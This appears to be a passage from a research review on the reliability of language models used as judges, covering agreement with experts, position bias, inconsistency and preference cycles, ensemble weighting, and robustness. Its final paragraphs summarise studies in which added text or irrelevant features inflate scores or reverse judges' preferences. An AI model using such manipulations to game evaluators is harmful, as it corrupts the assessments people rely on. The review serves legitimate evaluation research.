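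*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between chatbot answers, the best judges matched the experts' choice about 85% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement from 0 at chance level to 1 when perfect, was only about 0.5. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 at the paper's assumed chance rate of one third. The rest may come from ties, which the 85% figure excludes. MT-Bench also obscures differences between judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar kappas there, 0.49 and 0.47, but scored 0.88 and 0.28 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

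Position bias has become small in some newer judges, but not in all. Norman and colleagues measured it as the distance from an even split between the two positions and found 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, meaning Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the same prompts, so repeating prompts alone would have made it look very reliable. They used one prompt template and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the figures may differ in ordinary use.

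Liusie and colleagues addressed the effect of order but not of prompt wording. They used one simple prompt for each task and acknowledge that they didn't test others. Judgments also vary between repeated runs and between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time when the settings allowed random variation, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time.

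Another kind of inconsistency directly affects the product of experts, which assumes that a text's score stays the same whichever text it is compared with. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges' standards shift with the pair of answers they compare, although making the judge write down its criteria first reduces the problem. In *Who can we trust?* (2026), Qian, Sun and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a judge ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. No set of scores can fit such a cycle. When a judge's probabilities are very inconsistent, using only which text it prefers in each pair can give a better ranking than using the probabilities.

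Qian and colleagues, including Gales, therefore combine several judges and give less weight to those whose answers fit the common ranking poorly. This worked better than a plain average and needed no human ratings. But judges that share a bias can agree on a wrong answer, as can the members of an ensemble.

Neither of Vatsal Raina's two papers on comparative assessment tests whether an LLM judge can resist texts altered to fool it. Vyas Raina, Liusie and Gales did test this, and found that absolute scoring was much more vulnerable to added text that inflates scores than comparison was. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which introduced the RobustJudge testing framework, found that judges were still vulnerable but that some defences helped.

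Absolute scoring can be the safer format, however. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied answers with irrelevant features that judges tend to favour. These features reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases under comparison and 9% under absolute scoring. The two studies used different manipulations and measured different effects, so a format that resists one manipulation may still be vulnerable to the other. The product of experts offers no obvious protection, because the alteration is present in every comparison involving the altered text, and adding comparisons would not average out its effect.
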